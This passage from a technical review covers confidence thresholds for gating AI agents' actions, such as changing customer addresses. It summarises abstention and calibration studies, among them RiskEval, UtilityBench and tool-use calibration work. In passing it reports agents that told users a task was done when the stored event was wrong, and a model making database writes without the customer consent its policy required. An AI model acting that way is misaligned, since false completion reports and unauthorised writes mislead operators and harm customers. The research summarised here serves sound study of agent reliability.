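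The best threshold for logistic regression was 0.60, although the formula gives 0.80, because the formula applies to probabilities and the classifier's scores understated how often it was correct. The coverage and accuracy figures imply that it was correct on about 85% of tickets scoring between 0.60 and 0.70, which is above the break-even point, and about 73% of those scoring between 0.50 and 0.60, which is below it. Using a threshold of 0.80 would have raised the cost per ticket to 0.556, 18% more than necessary. DistilBERT, a small neural network that Gupta trained on the same tickets, needed a threshold of 0.90.

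Gupta then repeated the exercise for logistic regression with 16 combinations of costs, choosing from a finer set of thresholds. The results below are for a sorting cost of 1. Savings are relative to the cheaper of two policies, sending every ticket automatically or leaving them all to a person.

| Cost of a wrong choice | Break-even probability | Chosen threshold | Average cost per ticket | Saving |
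|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.298 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.482 | 36.9% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.586 | 41.4% |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.684 | 31.6% |

Selective abstention beat both simple policies in 14 of the 16 combinations. It saves money only when having a person sort a ticket costs clearly less than a mistake. When both cost 2, the best policy was to send every ticket automatically, and when sorting cost 1.5 and a mistake cost 2, the chosen threshold did 0.2% worse than that policy.

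It also saved almost nothing with the language models in the study. Gupta asked four of them to sort 1,000 of the test tickets, with and without examples, and used other tickets to convert their stated confidence into realistic probabilities. In seven of the eight set-ups, no ticket reached 0.80, so a person had to sort all of them. In the eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples sorted 19 tickets, all correctly, and saved 1.9%. Leaving the rest to a person was justified, since even that set-up was right on only 47.7% of the tickets overall. But the comparison is weak evidence of what language models can do at their best, because these models were small, they saw at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories, and labels such as "Miscellaneous" are hard to guess.

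Gupta assumed that people always sort tickets correctly, but the result for logistic regression doesn't depend heavily on this assumption. If people's mistakes also cost 5, the threshold of 0.60 would still beat sending everything automatically unless people got about one in five of the held tickets wrong. But the held tickets are the difficult ones, so an operator should measure people's error rate on those, not on all tickets.

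### What if the costs are guesses?

One objection is that nobody knows C. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes that the relative costs of abstaining and making a mistake are hard to specify because they depend on the field, the users and the application. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume fixed, known costs but acknowledge that costs may be uncertain in practice. How much a bad estimate of C matters depends on how far it moves the threshold.

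| Action | C ten times too low | C half the true value | C correct | C double the true value | C ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual answer | 0.091 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.909 |
| Delivery address, customer notified | 0.499 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.952 | 0.990 |
| Delivery address | 0.845 | 0.965 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.998 |
| Deletion of the only copy of a file | 0.980 | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.9998 |

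Misjudging C shifts the threshold least where wrong writes do the most harm, but the size of the shift understates its effect. Lowering the threshold from 0.982 to 0.965 nearly doubles the error rate that the gate allows. The worst expected loss on a single write is a more informative measure. If the true C for a delivery address is 54.5 and the operator uses half that, the worst write the gate allows has an expected value of −0.96, a loss about equal to the gain from one correct write. If the estimate is ten times too low, the worst write has an expected value of −7.60.

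Overestimates do less damage per write. If the estimate is ten times too high, the gate holds back some writes it should have allowed, but each is worth at most 0.90. An overestimate can lose at most B on a single write, by blocking a correct one. An operator who is unsure should therefore choose a figure towards the high end. The losses can still add up, since a strict gate may hold back hundreds of good writes for every bad one it stops.

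The ticket study suggests that a threshold can still reduce costs when the operator's estimate of the cost of a wrong choice is moderately off. An operator who believed that a wrong choice cost 20 when it actually cost 5 would have set the threshold for logistic regression at 0.79. At 0.80, the cost was 27.2% lower than with no threshold, compared with 38.1% lower at the best setting.

An operator who sets a threshold without estimating C still assumes a value for it. Horvitz let LookOut's users set the thresholds directly, but observed that any threshold set by hand implies a judgment about how much harm mistakes do. Without a reviewer, a threshold of t implies that C is t/(1 − t) times B. An operator who picks 0.90 for address changes because it sounds strict has assumed that a wrong address does 9 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If 9 seems too low, the threshold is too low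 as well.

*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) proposes limiting the share of cases that a system may decline to decide, instead of setting error costs. This suits an operator whose staff can check only 50 held writes a day. But on a day with 200 doubtful requests, a strict limit would make the agent write the other 150 to the database. For writes, the operator should instead limit how many cases go to a person and hold the rest.

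The exact value of C hardly matters for writes that would do the most harm if wrong. An operator would need a very long record of correct deletions to show that an agent meets the threshold for deleting the only copy of a file, whether that threshold is 0.996 or 0.999. Ruling out an error rate above 0.2% with 95% confidence takes about 1,500 deletions without a mistake. Until an agent has such a record, it shouldn't make these deletions on its own.

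## Whether models hold back when errors are costly

An operator who has estimated the harm of a wrong address change at 54.5 units could put that figure in the agent's instructions and let the agent decide when it is sure enough to make the change. This works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right, convert the figure into a confidence threshold, and hold back when its estimate is below that threshold. Researchers have mostly tested this on questions, where holding back means declining to answer.

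### RiskEval

In their RiskEval test, Wang and colleagues gave models a prompt that stated the scoring rule given earlier (1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, −λ for a wrong one). They varied λ from 0.1 to 100 and changed nothing else. When λ is 0.1, a model should answer if it is at least 9% sure, and when λ is 100, only if it is at least 99% sure. The model replied with an answer and a numerical confidence, or with the word "ABSTAIN".

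They tested ten models from 2025, many of them smaller, cheaper versions, on three sets of questions. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has very hard questions written by experts, GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems.

The penalty hardly affected how often the models abstained. They answered almost everything, even where they should have abstained on most questions under the rule. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is correct, since the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect whether an answer is right. A second prompt telling the models to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

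Wang and colleagues also measured policy consistency, the share of decisions that match the threshold rule when it is applied to the model's stated confidence. Consistency was high for penalties up to 5 but dropped sharply at 10 and above on the two harder sets. Averaged over penalties of 10 or more, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 on HLE. High consistency isn't necessarily good, because a model that reports 99.9% confidence in every answer is perfectly consistent when it answers every question.

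They then let code make the decision afterwards, keeping an answer only if its stated confidence reached the threshold for that penalty. To compare penalties, they divided each score by 1 + λ. For a single penalty, the resulting score simplifies to

score = coverage × (accuracy of the answers given − threshold)

A model that always abstains scores 0. A model scores above 0 only if its accepted answers are right more often than the threshold requires. The table gives the averages on HLE for penalties of 10 or more.

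| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error (ECE) | Score, model decides | Score, code decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.888 | 0.499 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.847 | 0.726 | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.670 | 0.580 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.506 | 0.479 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.907 | 0.841 | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.772 | 0.786 | −0.842 | −0.185 |
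| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.741 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemma 3n | 0.875 | 0.846 | −0.862 | −0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 0.761 | 0.474 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.935 | 0.816 | −0.790 | −0.369 |

Having code apply the threshold raised every score by between 0.31 and 0.69. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had useful confidence estimates but failed to act on them. Their HLE results don't support the claim that the estimates were useful. The calibration errors are very large, and all ten scores are still negative when code applies the threshold, because the answers that passed were right less often than the threshold required. Holding back every answer would have scored higher than all ten models did. GPT-5-nano came closest to zero because its stated confidence averaged only about 51%, so the rule rejected nearly all its answers.

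The outside rule worked better on benchmarks where the models were more accurate. At the same penalties, most scores with the rule were close to zero on GPQA Diamond, and nine of the ten were positive on GSM8K. The positive GSM8K scores were at most 0.030, but a perfect score at a penalty of 10 is only 0.09. GPT-5-nano did slightly worse on GSM8K with the rule than without it because it understated its confidence, which led the code to discard correct answers.

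RiskEval therefore shows that these models didn't adapt to the stakes they were given, but not that their confidence was good enough to use. The prompt may also have contributed, since the request for the model's "best answer" came straight after the scoring rule.

### Wording matters more than the price

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of the confidence threshold for answering. The main test used 12 versions of four small open models on short factual questions. The prompt stated the threshold, so the models did not have to calculate it. With a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. An operator who tested only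 the added line would have thought it made the models careful, although they abstained about as often whatever the threshold.

Moon also removed the need to estimate confidence by showing the model an answer it had given earlier and telling it how likely that answer was to be correct. If the stated likelihood was 80%, for example, the model should give the answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, so better confidence estimates alone wouldn't have helped these models.

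Larger models respond more to the cost of errors. Moon cites a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as the confidence threshold for answering rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) tested newer models on questions where the harm from an error varies. Half of its 15,000 questions can't be answered, for example because information is missing. Language models ranked the questions by how serious a failure would be, and their ranking correlated at 0.71 with one from 25 human annotators. The table shows four models' scores with three prompts, from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best).

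| Model | No extra prompt | Hint that refusing is allowed | Instruction to weigh the risk first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

The plain hint did better than the instruction to think about consequences in three of the four models. The comparison favours the hint somewhat, because refusing is correct on half the questions, so anything that makes a model refuse more often overall raises its score. The models also had to judge the stakes for themselves, which is harder than responding to a stated penalty.

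A more capable model isn't necessarily better at holding back. Lei and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it refused only 62% of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall score was slightly lower. Turning on extended reasoning also increased correct answers and reduced correct refusals in all four models they tried.

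Models also differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a multiple-choice test on Arctic science, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when the correct option was available, while ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one raised abstention by at most 11 points in any model. Operators who tune an instruction on one model should measure its effect again after switching to another.

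### What models learn from costly failures

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models experience of failure as well as a warning. Each model received nine contracts in a row, each for a piece of Python code, which it could accept or decline. Before each new offer, the model saw its earlier results and total profit. Success earned $1 and failure cost $1, so a model should accept if it was more than 50% sure it would succeed. Half the contracts were beyond the model's ability, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, as would declining every contract, while perfect judgment would earn 50 cents per contract. The experiment had 512 such sequences.

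Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more cautious, accepting about half the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed around zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became more cautious and earned much more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnet models.

The models that improved had learned little about which contracts they could complete. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, so its profit came from keeping the same ranking but requiring more confidence before accepting a contract. For example, a model that earns $1 per success and loses $1 per failure breaks even if it accepts 100 contracts and completes 50. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about and completes 32, it makes $14. Every model remained overconfident, predicting success more than half the time despite failing half the time.

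Barkan and colleagues also found that every model's decisions were fairly consistent with its stated chance of success. This seems to contradict RiskEval, but they inferred each model's confidence threshold from its behaviour and kept the penalty for failure constant. In RiskEval, Wang and colleagues calculated the threshold with a formula and varied the penalty. Both results make sense if each model uses its own threshold, which barely changes when the prompt states a different penalty.

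In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that a model's confidence affects whether it abstains from answering. They altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, to strengthen or weaken its signals of confidence. It abstained less when the signals were strengthened and more when they were weakened. Larger models in the study also abstained more when told to use a higher confidence threshold, but not by the right amount. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of multiple-choice questions when told to do so only below 10% confidence. With four options, even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right.

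The contract experiment gave the model favourable conditions for learning from mistakes. The model received immediate feedback on every failure and was instructed to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. An agent that edits customer records gets no such feedback when a wrong write raises no error, so its history contains a long run of apparent successes.

Working on a task also doesn't reliably make a model's estimate more realistic. In a third experiment, ten models tried to fix bugs in existing software and estimated their chance of success after every tool call. All were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. An agent that pauses to reconsider just before an irreversible last step may be judging its work when its estimate is least accurate.

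### When an action has a price

Few experiments penalize actions rather than answers. The closest is *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. An agent could search again or answer from what it knew, with at most eight actions.

When the tool was failing, the models whose judgments the researchers recorded called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one unprompted. When the surrounding software forced it to answer, it got 114 right.

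The researchers then tested two additions to the prompt separately. One was a rule to answer after five useless results in a row, and the other was a penalty of 0.05 per search against a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They measured how much the decision to stop depended on the run of useless results, with 0 meaning not at all. Only two of the four open models followed the written rule even partly, scoring 0.08 and 0.09, compared with 0.33 and 0.37 when software enforced it. With the penalty in the prompt, the three smaller models mostly waited until their last permitted action, and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question regardless of the evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose decision to stop depended partly on the evidence without any prompting.

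An unnecessary search does little harm, so this doesn't show how an agent would respond to a stated penalty for a wrong write. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) tests something closer to that decision, although it doesn't vary the penalty. It withheld one decisive record from three agents in 43 cases. Their rate of acting fell by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted about half the time. In nearly all the cases where they acted, they called the tool that should have returned the missing record at some point, though possibly only after acting.

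None of these experiments tests whether an agent holds back more when a write would do more damage. The tests that state a penalty for errors also rely heavily on small or older models. Current frontier models may respond better, but an operator would have to test this before depending on it.

### Training a model to hold back

If stating a penalty for errors in the prompt has little effect, an operator could apply the penalty during training instead. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small model on school mathematics, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deducting a penalty for a wrong answer. At the start of training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining had the same expected reward at a penalty of 2.34 (0.701/0.299).

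Below the break-even penalty, the model kept answering. With a penalty 25% above it, the model still answered 94% of problems, because training soon raised its accuracy past the 75% it needed to gain from answering. With a penalty four times the break-even value, it needed 90% accuracy, but two runs reached only 80% and 77%, and in both the model then stopped answering altogether. It would have gained by still answering the problems it found easy, but training had taught it a single policy for all problems.

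*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, the study by Zhang and colleagues that favours a threshold outside the model, examines what such training actually improves. A model that gives fewer wrong answers may have become better at answering, or better at choosing what to hold back. For coverage c, the study splits the error rate among accepted answers as follows:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

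Here r₀ is the original error rate with no abstention. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrected, as a share of the questions answered. G_dis is the share of held-back questions that the original model would have got wrong.

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A separate program withholds 30 of its answers, 24 of them wrong, which leaves 16 errors in 70 answers, or 22.9%. A trained model also declines to answer 30 questions, including 24 the original got wrong, but it correctly answers 7 of the other 16. It makes 9 errors in 70 answers, or 12.9%. The lower error rate makes the trained model look much better at abstaining, but G_dis is 0.80 for both.

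The study found much the same with TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain. Of the questions on which the TruthRL model abstained, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. Applying an outside threshold to the original model gave a figure of 84.6% when the score was based on how much ten further answers differed in meaning, but only 59.5% with a cruder score based on word probabilities. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

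Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and used an outside threshold to decide which answers to keep. With a small classifier that read the model's internal state, this gave an average error rate 1.5 percentage points below TruthRL's at the same coverage. All of that improvement came from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, where the error rate was 5.05 points lower. On the other two, it was 0.30 points higher on average. A stronger reason to use an outside threshold is that an operator can adjust it at any time. By contrast, retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

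The study covered only factual questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with agents left for later work. Error rates were around 26% in the comparison with TruthRL, which is far too high for an agent that changes addresses. Training for accuracy sometimes weakened a model's own confidence signals, so an operator who retrains a model should refit the program that scores its confidence.

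Training can work better when the penalty for errors is fixed. Moon cites work from 2025 in which models trained separately for each penalty outperformed an external threshold when penalties were high. A single model given the penalty in its prompt responded to it only weakly.

### Instruction, training or code

Instructing the model is the easiest option to try, because it needs no examples and works with models available only through an API. *I-CALM* (2026) combined stated payoffs, a request for the model's confidence and guidance about honesty. This combination reduced the share of wrong answers among those the model gave. An agent should at least have an explicit way to hold a write, such as a tool that sends the request back with a question, because Moon's results suggest that naming the option has a large effect. The operator should then count how many good writes the agent holds.

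Training makes most sense for improving the writes themselves, or for a high-volume job where every mistake does about the same harm. It is less suited to an agent that makes many kinds of write, because the harm from a mistake differs between them and changes over time. For example, if the operator starts notifying customers of address changes, the threshold falls from 0.982 to 0.909. If the threshold is set in code, the operator can edit one number, whereas a trained policy might need another round of training.

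Code also guarantees that a higher threshold never lets more writes through, which a prompt or a trained policy can't guarantee. Its weakness is the score it uses. Moon applied an outside threshold to each model's own judgment of whether its answer was true, after correcting that judgment against known results. With corrections from the same questions, this clearly beat the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%, but the advantage was uncertain at 75%. With corrections from a different question set, it did worse than the prompt at 75%. An operator should therefore correct the scores using writes like those the agent will make, and compare the gate with a policy of holding every write. On HLE, RiskEval's outside rule did much better than the models' own decisions, but for all ten models it scored worse than abstaining on every question.

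*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and trains a separate controller to choose what kind of step the agent takes next. The controller learns by trying different steps from the same starting point, with penalties for each interaction and for irreversible actions without the required authorisation. This training requires a test environment that can return to an earlier state, which a live customer database usually can't do.

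For most agents that write to records, the confidence threshold should be set in code, with a separate value for each class of write. The prompt can still instruct the agent to report what it is unsure of, such as a second customer named J. Silva. If the agent doesn't report the second customer and gives the one on Mill Road a confidence of 0.99, the write will pass a threshold of 0.982.

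## Whether confidence tested on questions holds for tool use

A threshold set in code is only as good as the confidence score it is applied to. Most methods for scoring a language model's confidence come from work on short-answer questions, where the model replies once and a program compares the reply with a reference answer. There are good reasons to doubt that a score that works there will also work when the same model searches a database and edits what it finds. Several of these reasons come from the survey by Lin and colleagues, which reviews 120 papers on the subject.

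A wrong answer to one test question doesn't affect the next, but each step an agent takes starts from the result of the previous one, so errors build on earlier errors. Even small error rates add up over a long task. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time, 50 steps about 61%, and 100 steps about 37%.

An early mistake may also make later steps look safer than they are. Mao (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, argues that a confidently wrong action can produce a misleading tool result, which raises the model's apparent certainty at the next step. Mao has not yet measured this, but the address change shows how it could happen. Once the agent opens the file of the Silva on Mill Road, it sees a real customer with the right name and an address that can be changed, and nothing in the file shows that another Silva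 exists.

Tools also add uncertainty that the model can't detect by examining itself. A search index may be out of date, or a service may have changed since the agent last used it. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested the second case by giving agents experience with one version of a service and then changing the service. With incomplete documentation, agents with no experience completed 63% of tasks, agents whose experience was still valid completed all of them, and agents with outdated experience completed only 23%. Even with full documentation, where the tool's definition listed a field called "guests", agents used to the earlier version still wrote to "attendees", and only 49% of their tasks succeeded.

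Calibrating an agent's confidence requires known results, but an operator may learn late or never whether a write was correct. In the same experiments, the service accepted the outdated calls without an error, and the agents told the user that the task was done. One agent reported a meeting with two named attendees when the calendar had stored an event with no participants. Suppose an agent makes 100 writes at 95% confidence and all of them return a success message, but 20 are wrong. The agent would look underconfident by 5 percentage points if the operator relied on the success messages, when it is actually overconfident by 15.

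A benchmark's own labels can also miss policy violations. *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026) examined every database write that several models made on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service jobs whose policy requires the customer's explicit consent before each write. Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 28.8% of its airline writes, according to a language model acting as judge, but 36.4% of its airline writes were in runs that the benchmark passed. At least 7.6% of those writes therefore broke the policy in runs that passed.

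### Calibrated steps and uncalibrated trajectories

Users care about whether the whole job succeeds, but most confidence scores describe a single output. Multiplying the scores for each step can give the wrong probability of success for the whole job, even when every score is perfectly calibrated.

Suppose the agent has to change J. Silva's billing address and then the delivery address, but two customers have that name. It picks one at random and uses that customer's file for both changes. Each change is right half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance that both changes are right, but the actual chance is 50%, because both are right whenever the agent picked the right customer.

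Now suppose a shop has one kettle left, two customers have ordered it, and a coin toss decides whose order the agent enters first. Each order succeeds half the time, so 50% is again calibrated for each, and the product is again 25%, but the two orders never both succeed.

Lin and colleagues prove the general point with a coin that determines the success of both steps. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each step is right, and ρ is the correlation between the two results, then

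Pr(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

For the two addresses, ρ is 1 and the formula gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. For the kettle, ρ is −1 and the formula gives 0. The scores for the individual steps contain no information about ρ.

The 61% figure for 50 steps therefore depends heavily on assuming that errors are independent. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 99% of its runs without an error if all the errors fall in the same runs, but only 50% if no two errors fall in the same run. An operator who knows only the accuracy per step can't tell which of these applies.

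The chance that every step is right equals the chance that the first is right, times the chance that the second is right given that the first was, and so on. Estimating each of these conditional chances requires past runs that reached that step without an error, and there are fewer of those at each later step. The product also equals the success rate of the whole job only if errors can't be repaired, but some agents notice a failed call and try again. With enough finished runs, it is simpler to ask the agent for the probability that the whole job will succeed and compare its answers with the outcomes.

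In practice, linked errors seem to make the simple product lower than the actual share of runs without a wrong step. Lin and colleagues measured this on ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent does chores through text commands. They counted a step as right if it didn't take the agent further from its goal. For one model, multiplying the accuracy of each step predicted that 49.0% of runs would have no wrong step in the first 20, but the actual figure was 62.2%. Over 50 steps, the prediction was 13.9% and the actual figure was 27.4%.

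If linked errors make the product of the step confidences too low, estimates that are too high must have another cause, most likely overconfidence at each step. An agent that claims 99% confidence per step but succeeds 97% of the time is off by only two points. Over 50 independent steps, however, its claims multiply to 61%, while its actual success rate is 22%. Lin and colleagues found this pattern in chains of four unrelated questions, where calibration errors (ECE) of 0.16–0.20 per step became 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain. In the one condition where mistakes were measurably linked, overconfidence at the steps accounted for a gap of 0.468 and the links for only 0.048.

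### Stated confidence during a run

Lin and colleagues also asked agents at every step how likely they were to eventually succeed. One test used 300 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one article. The agent had at most six steps, and at each one it could search or give its final answer. The other test, ALFWorld, allowed up to 50 steps.

They compared the agents' forecasts with a baseline formula, fitted to other runs, that predicts success from the number of steps taken so far. It doesn't use the task, the tool results or anything the agent wrote.

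| Task and model | Success rate | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Step count: ECE | Step count: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 65.7% | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 51.4% | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 31.7% | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On HotpotQA, the agent's forecast ranked runs slightly better than the step count did, but the difference was too small to rely on after correcting for multiple comparisons. On ALFWorld, the step count was clearly better on both measures. Llama's AUROC of 0.293 is well below chance, so its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that failed, and trusting them would have been worse than ignoring them.

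A fourth test repeated the HotpotQA questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and stronger model. The model succeeded on 71.7% of them, but its calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of Qwen2.5-32B. Its forecasts still ranked runs better than the step count did, though the step count was no better than chance on such short runs.

The step count predicts success well on ALFWorld because successful runs end early and failing ones continue until the steps run out. Agents took 16 steps on average on the easiest type of chore and succeeded 97% of the time, while on the hardest they took 46 steps and succeeded 14% of the time. The step count can help stop runs that have gone on too long, but it gives every run at the same step the same score, so it can't help a gate choose between two address changes that both come at step three. Its high AUROC comes from comparing early moments in some runs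 with late moments in others. The result is better read as evidence that the agents' forecasts were poor than as a reason to gate writes by step count.

An average over a whole run can also hide large errors. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts on HotpotQA were too low by 16.6 points at the first step and too high by 32.0 points at the sixth. In all four combinations of model and task, the model became more overconfident towards the end.

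| Task and model | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30.1 | +83.2 |

A positive gap means the forecast was higher than the actual success rate. Gemini's late figure rests on only 13 forecasts. The drift arises partly because most runs still going at a late step are in trouble, and the agents didn't lower their forecasts nearly enough to reflect that. Late overconfidence matters for writes because an agent usually searches first and changes the record near the end. Correcting all of Qwen2.5-32B's HotpotQA forecasts with a single formula cut the overall ECE to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged.

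On ALFWorld, both models' confidence that their next step would be right was too low, even late in a run, when their confidence that they would finish the task was far too high. An operator who tests the accuracy of one kind of confidence therefore learns little about the accuracy of the other.

The exact step labels on ALFWorld also show where runs went wrong. Among runs with at least one error, the first came about 35% of the way through for Qwen3.5-9B and 20% for Llama, and both models were about 85% confident in that action. In roughly 60% of these runs, the agent later got back to needing no more steps than it had before the error. Yet only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's went on to succeed, because undoing the damage had used up the available steps. ALFWorld is a household game, very different from a customer database, and Lin and colleagues tested only small models on it. But a check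 that waits for the agent to express doubt would have missed most of these first errors.

### Search results and code

The type of tool also matters. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a search tool with a code interpreter, using one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three set-ups. In the first, the model answered from memory. In the second, its prompt included instructions for using the tool, and in the third, it had also been trained with reinforcement learning to use the tool well. The search tasks were factual questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA. The code tasks were mathematics problems, including those from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

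They measured the model's average stated confidence on wrong answers, using only questions it got wrong in all three set-ups so that question difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. Ideally, this confidence would be low.

| Tool and test | Accuracy: no tool | Accuracy: prompted | Accuracy: trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Confidence when wrong: prompted | Confidence when wrong: trained |
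|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, NQ | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more accurate but also more confident in its mistakes, while code made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues attribute this difference to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search almost always returns something, and the model's confidence may rise just because it has searched.

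Comparing the first and third set-ups overstates the effect of having the tool. On NQ, prompting the model to use search raised its confidence on wrong answers from 0.879 to 0.901, and training raised it further to 0.948. Confidence on wrong answers can also fall without calibration improving. On AIME 2024, prompting the model to use code lowered that confidence by about 5 points, but it also lowered accuracy by about 8. Even after training, the model's confidence on wrong answers was 87%.

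It isn't clear whether a write is more like running code or searching. Xuan and colleagues group SQL database queries with code because they return definite results and errors. An update returns an error if the command is malformed, but the change to the wrong Silva's file was a valid command, and the success message showed only that it had run. If the explanation is right, such a message could raise the agent's confidence in the same way as an irrelevant search result, though nobody seems to have tested this.

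### Training an agent to report its confidence

Xuan and colleagues then trained search agents with a reward for both correct answers and realistic confidence. An existing reward of this kind subtracts a penalty based on the Brier score. For a stated confidence q, a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². At zero confidence, correct and wrong answers both score 0, so the model can avoid any loss by giving wrong answers with zero confidence. The 3-billion-parameter model trained this way had a low ECE on NQ (0.091), but its accuracy was only 22.3%, compared with 43.1% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

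Their own version separates the two cases:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much confidence affects the score. With both at 1, a correct answer scores between 1 and 2, and a wrong one between −1 and 0. Even the least confident correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, but the model still scores best when its confidence is high on correct answers and low on wrong ones.

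With this reward, the same small model reached 45.5% accuracy on NQ. Its ECE fell from 0.528 to 0.303 and its AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.699. Both measures also improved on SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions the model hadn't trained on, where ECE fell from 0.610 to 0.192 and AUROC rose from 0.702 to 0.763. Two other models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, improved on both measures on these questions too.

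The trained agents then answered the same questions using a commercial web search service instead of the fixed copy of Wikipedia used in training. Xuan and colleagues report better calibration with little change in accuracy. Discrimination was less consistent. AUROC rose from 0.659 to 0.823 for the 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 0.825 to 0.765 for Qwen3-4B, a drop that an operator checking only calibration error would have missed.

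A separate agent was trained with the same reward for mathematics with code, so its results show that the method works on another task, not that one agent's skill transfers between tasks. Expected calibration error fell from 0.151 to 0.057 on MATH-500, but it remained high on AIME 2024, where it fell from 0.692 to 0.573.

These results cover small models and tasks that end in a short answer. Training requires quick, reliable feedback on whether each answer is correct, and a wrong write that raises no error doesn't provide it. An ECE of 0.303 is also far too large for a gate that requires 90.9% confidence before changing an address.

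### Coding agents that judge their own work

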